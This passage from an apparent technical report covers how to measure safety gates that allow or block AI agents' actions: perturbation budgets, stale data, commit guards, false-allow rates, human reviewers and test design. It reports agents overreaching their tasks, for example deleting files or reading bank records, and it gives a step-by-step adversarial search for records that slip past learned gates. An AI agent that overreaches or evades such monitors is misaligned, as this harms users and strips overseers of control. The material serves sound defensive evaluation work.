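The same radius then means different things in different fields. A radius of 0.10 is ten percentage points for processor load, but a ratio for money on a logarithmic scale. If that scale ran from $1 to $10,000, a step of 0.10 would multiply or divide an amount by about 2.5, so a recorded $100 could stand for anything from $40 to $250. A developer has to show that errors of the resulting size are plausible for each field.

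The radius also applies to all the fields together. Delattre and colleagues measure drift as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If six fields are each off by 0.05, half the radius, the total drift is about 0.12 and the record is outside the budget.

Fields can drift by very different amounts. In the card data, the 95th percentile of drift was 0.055 for one field and 0.019 for another. The researchers compared three budget shapes, each set to cover 95% of injected faults. Certified autonomy, their measure of how much the gate allows, was 45% with a single radius, 48% with a separate limit for each field, and 62% with an ellipsoid, which still combines the fields but permits more drift in those that vary more. The false-allow rate was about 3.8% for all three, so the single radius blocked more actions without making the gate safer.

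A radius measured on one system may also be wrong for another. When the researchers repeated the fault injection through the software that feeds Marble, the fraud engine, the 95th percentile was 0.052. They set the radius to that value and tested it on separate transactions. For the types of fault the budget was meant to cover, 0.6% of tests produced a fault that exceeded the budget and changed Marble's decision, compared with 20.7% for swapped fields and key collisions.

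### How old the data may be

The drift also depends on how old the gate allows its data to be. Delattre and colleagues used the timestamps in the card transactions to measure how records for the same card changed over time. The 95th percentile of drift passed 0.10 after about 10 seconds. The results for longer limits were:

| Oldest data accepted | 60 seconds | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
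| 95th percentile of drift | 0.174 | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.306 |
| Total false-allow rate | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| In-budget false-allow rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The in-budget rate stays at zero because it excludes any action whose data drifted outside the budget. A developer who reported only this rate could start accepting four-month-old data without changing the reported figure, even though the harm would appear in the total rate.

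More than half of the drift at 120 days occurred within the first minute. For this data, lowering the age limit from six hours to 30 minutes would help somewhat, but the drift would still be more than twice the radius. A second analysis with finer time steps found total false-allow rates of 3–5% at 30–90 seconds, and the paper doesn't explain why these are higher than the 1.8% in the table. There were too few repeated reads to estimate the rate reliably for limits of a second or less. None of the limits under a minute with enough data kept the rate below 1%, so the researchers recommend recalculating the score immediately before the decision.

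The ten-second result applies only to these card records and this radius. A customer's country might remain correct for years, while the free capacity of a busy server could change in under a second. Each field needs its own age limit, based on how quickly it changes.

### When the component that builds the record fails

All of these budgets assume that the software that builds the record works properly. Delattre and colleagues tested this assumption by making that software corrupt a field at random. The gate treated the source label it received as correct. Its false-allow rate rose from zero to 0.25% with 5% of records corrupted, and to 1.7% with 40% corrupted.

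A rate of 1.7% is low for such a badly damaged component, probably because random corruption seldom affects a case where it matters. An attacker who controlled the component could choose those cases. In a separate test with fabricated records, a gate with a radius of 0.10, which is meant to cover only small errors, allowed none of the records that were up to 0.20 from the truth, 28% of those at 0.40, and all of those at 0.80.

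### Stale data that do no harm

A developer might block any action if something has changed since the agent read its data. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much useful work this would prevent. In one of their examples, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to put it into use. Before the action takes effect, another process either adds an audit entry or marks the validation as failed. Both changes give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the action unsafe.

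The researchers built harmful and harmless changes of this kind for 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting an access role. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and timed each change to fall between the agent's read and its write. They compared three commit guards, which are checks that run at the moment of the write:

- **Epoch guard:** blocks the write if anything in the system has changed.
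- **Version guard:** blocks the write if the record has a new version number.
- **Predicate guard:** checks again whether the conditions that make the action safe still hold.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Epoch | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Each row covers 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change and 1,600 a harmless one. The predicate guard's 74.4% includes decisions in which another process produced the safe final result. Counting these results adds about 20 percentage points for each guard. The agent's own safe writes make up roughly 9% of decisions with the epoch guard, 18% with the version guard and 55% with the predicate guard.

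The guards ranked in the same order on 3,456 replayed proposals from three small language models. When the version guard used the version number that the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The models sometimes wrote the wrong number, which could happen to match the new version after a harmful change. There were no unsafe writes when the software recorded the version number itself.

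A version guard blocks harmless actions more often when more of the changes are harmless. In a test with 16 processes changing data at random times, it blocked harmless actions in 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when 70% were.

The timing of the changes also had a large effect. A separate check followed by an unconditional write led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of decisions when the researchers forced every change to occur between the two steps. With random timing, the rate was never above 0.2%. The forced test gives a worst-case rate, while the random test gives an expected rate for one simulated workload. An attacker who can time a change could bring the real rate closer to the worst case.

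The predicate guard can also let unsafe actions through, because it checks only the conditions that someone has written down. It allowed all five tested hazards that fell outside those conditions, while the other two guards blocked three of them. In one hazard that all three guards missed, another job started using a file just before the agent deleted it. Adding a check for such uses blocked the deletion if the other job had already saved its change, but when the two operations overlapped, the deletion still went through in all 100 trials. Making both operations wait for the same lock fixed the problem.

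*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with an £80 refund that an agent may issue under a £100 limit. The refund is still safe if the limit falls to £90, but not if it falls to £50. In the paper's tests, a rule that made the agent plan again after every change rejected all 84,000 actions that were still safe. Rechecking the relevant conditions rejected none of them and allowed no unsafe action. But the tests repeated only 15 distinct cases, and both studies fixed the mix of harmful and harmless changes in advance. The studies therefore show that blocking actions after every change can waste a lot of work, but not how much it would waste in a particular business.

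If the software can read a current value and act on it in one step, rechecking the policy's conditions is usually better than widening the budget to cover late changes. The budget is still needed for errors that rereading wouldn't correct, as when a registry keeps returning the wrong service tier.

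## Defining the false-allow rate and the autonomy share

Once a developer has declared a perturbation budget, a tester can count the gate's false allows. The tester can then calculate a rate by dividing that count by the number of unsafe proposals, allowed actions or all proposals, and each of these rates measures something different. The tester also has to decide whether to count an action that might become unsafe as one full false allow or weight it by the probability that it becomes unsafe.

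### Rates and their denominators

As a made-up example, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions. Within the declared budget, 7,000 are robust-safe and 1,000 are witnesses. The other 2,000 are already unsafe as observed. A point gate classifies the observed record correctly for 99% of each group. A neighborhood gate never allows a witness or an unsafe action, but it allows only 35% of the robust-safe actions.

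| Group | Proposals | Point gate allows | Neighborhood gate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-safe | 7,000 | 6,930 | 2,450 |
| Witness | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Unsafe as observed | 2,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,940 | 2,450 |

Let *N* be the number of proposals, *A* the number the gate allows, *U* the number that are unsafe, and *F* the number of false allows. Let *R* be the number of robust-safe cases and *S* the number of those that the gate allows. In the "as observed" column below, *U* includes only actions that are unsafe under the observed record, so *U* is 2,000. In the worst-case columns, *U* also includes the witnesses, so *U* is 3,000.

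| Rate | Formula | Point gate, as observed | Point gate, worst case | Neighborhood gate, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | *F*/*U* | 1.0% | 33.7% | 0% |
| False-allow rate | *F*/*A* | 0.25% | 12.7% | 0% |
| False allows per proposal | *F*/*N* | 0.2% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Autonomy share | *A*/*N* | 79.4% | 79.4% | 24.5% |
| Robust-safe coverage | *S*/*R* | 99% | 99% | 35% |

About one in 400 of the actions that the point gate allows is unsafe, judging by the observed records. If the records are wrong by as much as the budget permits, about one in eight could be unsafe.

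A tester can measure the miss rate by planting unsafe actions, because the rate doesn't depend on how common unsafe proposals are. The false-allow rate does, since it equals the miss rate times the share of proposals that are unsafe, divided by the autonomy share. For the point gate as observed, that is 0.01 × 0.20 ÷ 0.794, or 0.25%. The same gate would have a false-allow rate of 0.02% if only 200 of the 10,000 proposals were unsafe, and 3.9% if 8,000 were.

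The miss rate is therefore the right figure for comparing gates on planted attacks, or when an attacker controls how many unsafe proposals arrive. The false-allow rate suits someone who must rely on the actions that went through, such as an auditor checking completed refunds. False allows per proposal help forecast losses. At a rate of 0.2%, an agent that proposes 50,000 refunds a month would make about 100 unsafe ones.

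Every rate except the miss rate also depends on whether the tester counts routine safe actions as proposals. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow most actions, including file reads, before they reach the model. Suppose that out of 1,000 actions, the rules allow 900 safe ones and the model allows 80 of the other 100, including two unsafe ones. The model alone has a false-allow rate of 2.5% and an autonomy share of 80%, while the whole system has a false-allow rate of 0.2% and an autonomy share of 98%. A developer could improve both system figures by having the agent read more files.

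Two figures for the same gate can look contradictory when their denominators differ. In Delattre and colleagues' comparison on 6,032 witnesses, the learned neighborhood gate allowed 1.5% of the witnesses, or about 90, yet 8.2% of the actions it allowed were unsafe somewhere in the budget. If those witnesses were its only false allows, the gate allowed about 1,100 actions in all.

### Worst-case and expected rates

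The point gate's 12.7% is a worst-case rate. An allowed action counts as a false allow if any deviation within the budget would make it unsafe, however unlikely that deviation is. To get an expected rate, a tester estimates the chance that each allowed action is actually unsafe and averages those chances.

In the credit-check example, the observed score is 0.46, and the limit is 0.60 for a credit check and 0.52 for a sanctions screen. Suppose 2% of source labels are wrong, and the true score differs from the observed one by a random drift spread evenly between −0.10 and +0.10. If the label is right, the true score is at most 0.56, so approval is safe. If the label is wrong, the limit is 0.52, and approval is unsafe when the drift exceeds 0.06. The chance of that is 20%, because it covers 0.04 of a range 0.20 wide. The overall chance that approval is unsafe is 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%.

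Now suppose the observed score is 0.58. If the label is right, approval is unsafe when drift exceeds 0.02, which happens 40% of the time. If the label is wrong, approval is unsafe when drift exceeds −0.06, which happens 80% of the time. The overall chance that approval is unsafe is 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.80, or about 41%. The worst-case rate counts one false allow for each of the two scores, although approval at 0.58 is about 100 times as likely to cause harm.

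The gap between the two rates can therefore be small or very large. If each of the 990 witnesses that the point gate allowed had a 0.4% chance of being unsafe, they would add about four expected false allows to the 20 plainly unsafe actions, for an expected rate of 0.3%. If each had a 41% chance, the expected rate would be 5.3%. The worst-case rate is 12.7% in both cases.

A developer who knows these chances of harm can use them to allow more actions. With the costs assumed earlier for a $400 refund, allowing an action was cheaper than blocking it when the chance of harm was below about 0.5%. If approving the credit check had the same costs, a gate that minimized expected cost would approve it at a score of 0.46 and refuse it at 0.58, while a neighborhood gate would refuse both. The approval at 0.46 depends on the estimate that 2% of the labels are wrong. If 5% were wrong, the chance of harm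 at that score would be 1%, and the gate should refuse.

Errors can also occur in clusters, which the average doesn't show. If the wrong labels all come from one registry that fails 2% of the time, the chance of harm at 0.46 is zero on most days and 20% during a failure. The expected rate over a year is still 0.4%, but an agent that approves thousands of transactions during one failure could do a lot of damage.

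An expected rate is appropriate when someone has measured how often faults occur and nobody can choose which cases to submit or when a fault happens. Otherwise, the worst-case rate is safer. The worst-case rate always needs a budget, because almost any action could become unsafe if the record could be wrong by any amount. An expected rate can be in-budget or total, and the total includes harm from escapes. A neighborhood gate can have a worst-case in-budget rate of zero and still have a total expected rate of several percent, as the tests with stale card data showed.

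### The most that a sound gate can allow

A gate is sound for a perturbation budget if it never allows an action that is unsafe under at least one perturbation within that budget. Delattre and colleagues prove that such a gate has a maximum autonomy share, which depends on the cases and not on how the gate works.

The proof uses the boundary distance, written *m*. Suppose *m* is less than the permitted drift *ε*. Then some permitted labels, together with a drift smaller than *ε*, make the action unsafe. That record lies within the budget, so a sound gate has to refuse. The gate can therefore allow only cases where *m* is at least *ε*, which gives

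Pr[allow] ≤ Pr[*m* ≥ *ε*].

In the example of 10,000 proposals, the maximum is 70%, the share of robust-safe cases. An exact neighborhood gate reaches this maximum because it allows all of those cases. Cases at a distance of exactly *ε* may or may not be robust-safe, depending on how the rule is worded. Under the sanctions limit, a credit-check score of 0.42 could really be 0.52, which is safe if the rule permits scores "up to 0.52" and unsafe if it requires scores "below 0.52". This hardly matters in practice, since Delattre and colleagues found only seven such cases in about 886,000 evaluations of card transactions.

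The same reasoning gives a minimum false-allow rate for gates that allow more actions than there are robust-safe proposals. The point gate allowed 7,940 actions, but only 7,000 proposals were robust-safe. Any gate that allows 7,940 must therefore allow at least 940 that are not robust-safe, so its worst-case false-allow rate is at least 11.8%. The point gate's rate is 12.7%, so better training would barely lower it. To lower the rate much more, the developer has to make the gate allow fewer actions or get more reliable data, which would justify a smaller budget.

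Shrinking the budget without better data raises the autonomy share but does not remove the danger. Delattre and colleagues tested an exact neighborhood gate on card transactions they had selected for being close to the limit. Cutting the radius from 0.10 to 0.02 lowered the share of these transactions that the gate refused from 99% to 75%. They reported a remaining exposure of 24%, which matches the share that the smaller radius newly allowed.

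They also calculated autonomy shares for natural traffic, meaning cases they had not selected for closeness to a limit:

| Cases | Gate | Autonomy share | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | Exact | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Server readings | Exact | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Rules based on payment and money-laundering law | Learned | 2.0–9.2% | 90.8–98.0% |
| Rules run in a policy engine | Learned | 12.3–13.6% | 86.4–87.7% |

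No sound gate could exceed the first two shares with those policies, data and budget. The learned gates ran on different cases, so the table doesn't show how much autonomy the exact gates would have had there. For the policy-engine rules, the paper reports that learned gates of this type allowed 27–37% of robust-safe cases. A share of 12.3–13.6% then implies that between a third and a half of all cases were robust-safe, so even a perfect gate would have left at least half of the decisions to people.

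Robust-safe coverage can therefore make a gate sound more useful than it is. For example, the exact gate for the server readings has 100% coverage but an autonomy share of 46%. The paper uses "certified autonomy" for both quantities, so readers have to check which one a number refers to.

### Comparing gates at equal autonomy

Classifiers that may decline to answer go back to a rule Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 1 − *c*, answers "negative" when it is below *c*, and declines in between. With *c* at 0.2, it answers only when one class has a probability above 80%.

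This form assumes that both kinds of wrong answer cost the same, but the same reasoning works for a gate, whose errors have different costs. In the $400 refund example, allowing costs 400*p* dollars on average and blocking costs 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the refund is unsafe. If asking a reviewer who never errs costs $1, allowing is cheapest when *p* is below 0.25%, blocking is cheapest when it is above 50%, and the gate should refer everything in between to the reviewer.

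Often nobody can put a number on how bad each outcome is. Selective classification, which Ray traces to work from 2010 and 2017, doesn't need such numbers because it measures how errors change as the classifier answers more cases. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the chance of a "silent" failure in a prediction the system has accepted. If the only answer a gate gives by itself is "allow", coverage is its autonomy share and selective risk is its false-allow rate. Figures from other classifiers are not directly comparable, because a confident "unsafe" would also count towards their coverage.

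*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains how to draw the curve that relates the two. The tester sorts *n* cases from most to least certain. For each *i* from 1 to *n*, the tester accepts the first *i* cases and plots their error rate against *i*/*n*. Each point corresponds to one setting of the gate's threshold. In the example of 10,000 proposals, a gate that ranked cases perfectly by boundary distance would have a worst-case false-allow rate of zero up to an autonomy share of 70%. The rate would then rise to 11.8% at 79.4% autonomy and 30% at full autonomy.

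Risk and coverage are strongly dependent, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out, because rejecting more cases usually lowers the error rate among the rest. So it is unfair to compare the point gate's 12.7% at 79.4% autonomy with the neighborhood gate's zero at 24.5%. The tester should first make the point gate stricter until it also allows 2,450 actions. If the gate drops allowed actions at random, its rate stays at 12.7%, which is about 312 potentially unsafe actions. If it drops the ones closest to a limit first, it might have no false allows left. The second comparison is a stricter test of the neighborhood gate and is more informative.

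One gate can also be better at 30% autonomy and worse at 80%, so the comparison should use the level at which the system will run. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of systems that assess scientific claims, reports risk at coverages of 80% and 90%. Many papers instead give the area under the whole curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets this area as the expected risk when someone picks the coverage at random, which is not how anyone would choose a gate's autonomy share. (Ray plots false blocks against misses, a related curve that a later section uses to set thresholds.)

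### A test with real fraud labels

Most of the policies that Delattre and colleagues tested are formulas, so an oracle can check every record within the budget. In one experiment, they instead used the real fraud labels in the card data as the policy. Fraud has no formula, so they could certify only a learned gate, which was a weak detector (AUC of about 0.72). They tested it on 3,000 transactions, 68 of them fraudulent, and let an attacker alter each record within the budget.

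| Gate | Autonomy share | "In-budget fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Certified gate | 37% | 4.4% |
| Point gate with the same autonomy | 37% | 53.2% |
| Point gate | 80% | 92.7% |

The percentages in the last column make sense as miss rates under attack, the shares of fraudulent transactions that the gate allows. They then correspond to about three, 36 and 63 of the 68 frauds. The paper describes the column as fraud in the "autonomous tranche", the transactions that the gate allows, which suggests a false-allow rate. The column can't be that, because an autonomy share of 37% is about 1,110 transactions, and 53.2% of those would be 590 frauds.

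As a share of allowed transactions, this is roughly 0.3% for the certified gate and 3.3% for the point gate with the same autonomy. These figures are approximate because the attack may also have changed how many transactions the gates allowed. The certified gate was still about 12 times better at equal autonomy. Reading 53.2% as the false-allow rate would wrongly imply that about half of all approved payments were fraudulent.

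The third row shows why the second is needed. Making the point gate stricter, without adding a certificate, lowered its miss rate from 92.7% to 53.2%, which accounts for almost half of the difference between the ordinary point gate and the certified one.

Another summary of the experiment includes a second certified gate, built with a different method, which allowed 72% of the legitimate transactions. It also allowed 41% of the frauds under attack, compared with 47–49% for a point gate with matched autonomy. The certificate guaranteed that small changes to the record would not reverse the gate's decision to allow a transaction, but that decision was often wrong to begin with.

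### Actions referred to people

A gate's own false-allow rate does not count the unsafe actions it refers to human reviewers, who then approve them. If the gate makes *F* false allows and refers *V* unsafe actions, and reviewers approve a share *h* of those referred, the system carries out *F* + *hV* unsafe actions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both parts. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach: they went beyond the assigned task, such as deleting an old timesheet or reading bank transactions. One group decided whether to approve each action by hand. A second saw only the ten actions that a language model had escalated, including all seven overreach actions. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask"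 or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Method | Overreach actions | Ran automatically | Approved by participants | Total carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 238 | 0 | 96 | 40.3% |
| Escalation by a model | 308 | 0 | 142 | 46.1% |
| Users' own rules | 245 | 15 | 133 | 60.4% |

The model had a miss rate of zero, but 46.1% of the overreach actions still went ahead. With users' own rules, the miss rate was 6%, and 60.4% of the overreach actions went ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they saw.

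These figures probably overstate how often people approve harmful actions. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Without that call, the first group's approval rate falls from 40.3% to 32.4%. The simulation also put no real money or data at risk. The comparison with the third group is the weakest, because Yan later recruited extra participants for that group alone, and its members saw only actions that their own rules referred to them.

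In the example of 10,000 proposals, suppose both gates refer everything they don't allow, and reviewers approve 40% of the plainly unsafe actions they see. The neighborhood gate allows none of these actions itself and refers all 2,000, so 800 are carried out. The point gate allows 20 and refers 1,980, so 812 are carried out. The gates' own figures differ, but the two systems carry out almost the same number of plainly unsafe actions. If the gates blocked actions that are unsafe as observed and referred only the doubtful ones, they would prevent nearly all of these plainly unsafe actions.

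A witness looks safe in the observed record, so a reviewer who sees only that record has no reason to reject it. Referring the credit-check case to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can find out which tool actually produced the score or run the check again.

People who approve actions all day may do much worse than Yan's participants. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that the number of prompts affects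 how well people review them.

The study's judge allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers approved 800 of the 937 that it blocked. If the judge had referred those 937 commands to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had responded in the same way, 916 commands (87%) would have gone through rather than 116 (11%). Testers would probably look harder at a rare prompt marked as suspicious, so 87% is a pessimistic estimate.

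Reviewer errors also change which actions are worth referring. For the $400 refund, a $1 review by someone who never errs was the cheapest option when the chance of harm was between 0.25% and 50%. If reviewers approve 40% of unsafe refunds, that range shrinks to between 0.42% and 0.62%. If they approve more than about half of them, referral is never the cheapest option, so the gate should decide every case itself.

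A better review screen may reduce these errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that restates what the user asked for and shows the combined consequence of the agent's actions. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions than reviewers who saw the same evidence as a log, and decided faster. The sample was too small to show how much the screen reduced unsafe approvals.

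## Estimating the rate from tests

A test estimates the false-allow rate of one particular gate, on one mix of cases, under one perturbation budget. If any of these changes during the test, the resulting figure doesn't describe a gate that anyone could deploy. A tester should therefore work in this order:

1. Freeze the gate, including its model version, prompt and thresholds. Declare the budget and the result that will count as a pass.
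2. Draw the cases and record the method of selection.
3. Label each case with an oracle, both as observed and, where possible, throughout the budget.
4. Perturb the cases, either at random or by searching for the most harmful deviation.
5. Count the allowed actions and the false allows among them.
6. Report both counts, with an interval that reflects the number of cases.

### A test with frozen thresholds

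*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tested a collision alarm for a simulated car in much this way. The alarm goes off when the car's controller has to work hard to avoid an obstacle. It doesn't block actions, but the same test design would suit a gate.

The researchers compared the new alarm with 15 detectors that use distance and speed. They used 100 scenarios, excluded from the results, to check the software. On another 500, they set each threshold so that it caused false alarms in at most 10% of harmless scenarios. They opened the 2,000 test scenarios only after freezing every threshold. They had also declared that the new alarm would pass if it was the only one to warn in time in more than 0.5% of scenarios, judged by the lower end of a 95% interval. It alone warned in time in 85 scenarios, or 4.25%, with an interval from 3.45% to 5.23%.

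They then reran the 2,000 scenarios under eleven perturbations, also declared in advance, without adjusting any threshold. Five disturbed the sensor readings with delays, noise or gaps, and six changed the car's friction, mass or motor and brake strength. Some of the results were:

| Condition | Avoidable collisions | Only the new alarm warned in time | Share of all scenarios | Share of avoidable collisions |
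|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 309 | 85 | 4.25% | 27.5% |
| Friction 25% lower | 402 | 94 | 4.70% | 23.4% |
| Readings 0.1 seconds late | 969 | 192 | 9.60% | 19.8% |
| Late, noisy and missing readings | 1,066 | 181 | 9.05% | 17.0% |

The alarm passed in all eleven conditions. Its share of all scenarios more than doubled under the worst sensor faults, but only because the car crashed more often, and its share of avoidable collisions fell. Similarly, a gate's false allows per proposal can rise under a fault while its miss rate stays the same.

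The results for the perturbed conditions don't cover false alarms, so noisy readings may also have set off the alarm in harmless scenarios. A gate test should report both the false allows and the autonomy share for each perturbation.

### Natural and enriched samples

A natural sample contains proposals in the same proportions as the agent makes them. A boundary-balanced sample contains extra cases near the policy's limits, and a witness-targeted sample consists mostly of witnesses. Delattre and colleagues drew one sample of each kind, each with 10,000 card transactions. The samples contained 636, 2,000 and 6,000 joint witnesses, respectively. A gate that checks labels and numbers separately allows every joint witness by definition. Dividing these false allows by the number of proposals would give the same gate a rate of 6.4%, 20% or 60%, depending on the sample.

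Even a natural sample represents only the agent that produced it. When Delattre and colleagues let four language models propose finance actions without a gate, between 8.7% and 47.4% of the actions that went through were unsafe within the budget, depending on the model. A developer who changes the agent's model should therefore draw a new sample.

Dangerous cases can be rare in a natural sample. If 1% of proposals are witnesses, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten, too few to show how the gate handles them. An enriched sample solves this problem, but the tester then has to reweight the results to match the natural mix.

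As an example, take the earlier mix of 70% robust-safe proposals, 10% witnesses and 20% that are unsafe as observed. A tester draws 400 cases from each group and runs a fairly strict gate on them:

| Group | Tested | Allowed | Share allowed | Natural share | Allowed per 100 natural proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-safe | 400 | 320 | 80% | 70% | 56.0 |
| Witness | 400 | 120 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
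| Unsafe as observed | 400 | 4 | 1% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,200 | 444 | | 100% | 59.2 |

Without reweighting, the worst-case false-allow rate would be 124 out of 444, or 28%, and the autonomy share would be 37%. The last column multiplies the share of each group that the gate allowed by that group's natural share. This gives a false-allow rate of 3.2 out of 59.2, or 5.4%, and an autonomy share of 59%. The unweighted figures would therefore overstate the false-allow rate about fivefold and understate the autonomy share.

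The natural shares are also estimates. If the tester found 100 witnesses in a log of 1,000 proposals, the 95% interval for their share is 8.3% to 12.0%. With the share of unsafe proposals held at 20%, this uncertainty alone gives a range of 4.5% to 6.5% for the false-allow rate.

Reweighting also assumes that the cases in each group resemble the natural ones. If the tester builds all the witnesses next to a limit, the gate may allow them at a different rate from ordinary witnesses, and reweighting can't correct for that. In the three samples of card transactions, a certified gate allowed 20.0%, 22.5% and 23.8% of the robust-safe cases, so how the cases were selected made little difference for that group.

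### Random deviations and searches for the worst one

To estimate an expected rate, a tester draws deviations at random, using the frequencies measured in the real system. The estimate is only as accurate as those frequencies. Random testing is a poor way to estimate a worst-case rate because it can easily miss a rare combination of errors.

In the credit-check example, approval at a score of 0.46 is unsafe only if the label is wrong and the score rises by enough, which has a probability of 0.4%. A tester who tries 100 random deviations will miss this combination 67% of the time, because 0.996¹⁰⁰ is about 0.67. A single test that changes the label and raises the score by the full 0.10 will find it.

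If the policy is a simple formula, the tester can calculate the worst permitted deviation directly. Otherwise the tester has to search. For a learned gate, one can start from a state that is truly unsafe and look for a record within the budget that the gate would allow:

1. List the permitted combinations of labels. In the main settings that Delattre and colleagues tested, there were only 8 to 18.
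2. For each combination, start from several random points within the permitted drift.
3. Change the numbers in small steps that make the gate more likely to allow the action. If the gate's internals are available, calculus gives the best direction. If not, try nearby values and keep the best.
4. After each step, bring the numbers back inside the budget and the fields' valid ranges.
5. Stop when the gate allows the action or the effort runs out.

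The failures a search finds are real, but it can miss others, so the share of cases in which it finds one is a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Ray makes the same point about his own attacks and notes that a guarantee needs a verified upper bound. Without one, a tester can still double the number of starting points and steps to see whether the rate rises, which would mean the original search was too weak.

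### Search results for learned gates

Delattre and colleagues attacked learned point gates in several experiments, with very different results:

| Test | False allows under attack |
|---|---|
| Finance | 1.7% |
| Security operations | 4.3% |
| Server monitoring | 15.0% |
| Policy limits changed after training | 47.5% |
| Labels from a policy engine, 24 settings | 30–47% |
| Scaling study on synthetic tools | 90–98% |

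The attacker in the first three tests knew the gate, its threshold, the policy and the budget. The policies and records differed between these domains, so more of the monitoring cases probably lay close to a limit.

The 47.5% also arose partly because the gate had learned the old limits, so the gate could be wrong even when the record was right. For example, if a limit fell from 0.60 to 0.52, a gate still using 0.60 would allow a score of 0.55 without any perturbation. An attacker can then use both the outdated limit and the errors in the record.

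The scaling study varied the number of tools from 4 to 32 and the number of numerical fields from 2 to 50. Its gates were right on 97.4–99.7% of observed records. Delattre and colleagues don't say what the 90–98% is a percentage of, but they report 100% beside it for a gate that combines separate checks. That gate allows every joint witness by definition, which suggests that both figures are shares of joint witnesses. Joint witnesses made up 7.8–9.7% of the records, so 90–98% of them would be about 7–9.5% of all records. If this reading is right, failures were about as common in the scaling study as in the three domains.

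The agent simulations show a similar effect. The learned point gate allowed the unsafe action in 100% of finance episodes built on joint witnesses, but only 32% of episodes with a mixture of attacks. A false-allow rate under attack means little unless the tester reports which cases the attacker started from.

### Intervals for a count of zero

The certified gates had no false allows in any of these searches. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances each gate had to fail. Suppose a gate allows 48 actions and none of them is unsafe. The usual confidence interval, which adds and subtracts a margin based on the observed rate, would run from 0% to 0%. That is too narrow, because a gate with a true rate of 2% would also produce no false allows in 48 actions about 38% of the time.

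If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false allows in *n* independent actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. This approximation is the rule of three.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same exact calculation for any count. In its usual two-sided form it leaves 2.5% on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula. The Wilson interval is an approximation that behaves well for small counts. For *k* false allows, with *r* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, it is

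[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

When *k* is zero, the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 48 actions, that is 3.84/51.84, or 7.4%. The methods compare as follows:

| Allowed actions, none unsafe | Wilson, two-sided | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | Exact, one-sided | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 37% | 31% | 38% |
| 48 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
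| 300 | 1.26% | 1.22% | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| 2,995 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Any of these methods is acceptable if the tester names it and chooses it in advance. The sample size matters far more than the choice of method. Delattre and colleagues checked 91 of their zero counts and reported Wilson limits that ranged widely. In one test, a gate allowed none of 17,200 unsafe records, so the upper limit on its miss rate was 0.022%. In another, based on payment law, the gate allowed only eight actions. All eight were safe, but the upper limit on the false-allow rate was 32%.

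To show at one-sided 95% confidence that a false-allow rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 allowed actions without a false allow. If the gate allows 5% of the actions the agent proposes, the agent has to propose about 59,900 actions to reach that number. If one of the allowed actions is a false allow, the tester needs about 4,740 allowed actions in total.

A gate that meets the target can also fail this test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the target, the chance of no false allows in 2,995 actions is only 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the gate needs a true rate of about 0.0035%. A developer who expects a few false allows should therefore plan a larger test that permits them.

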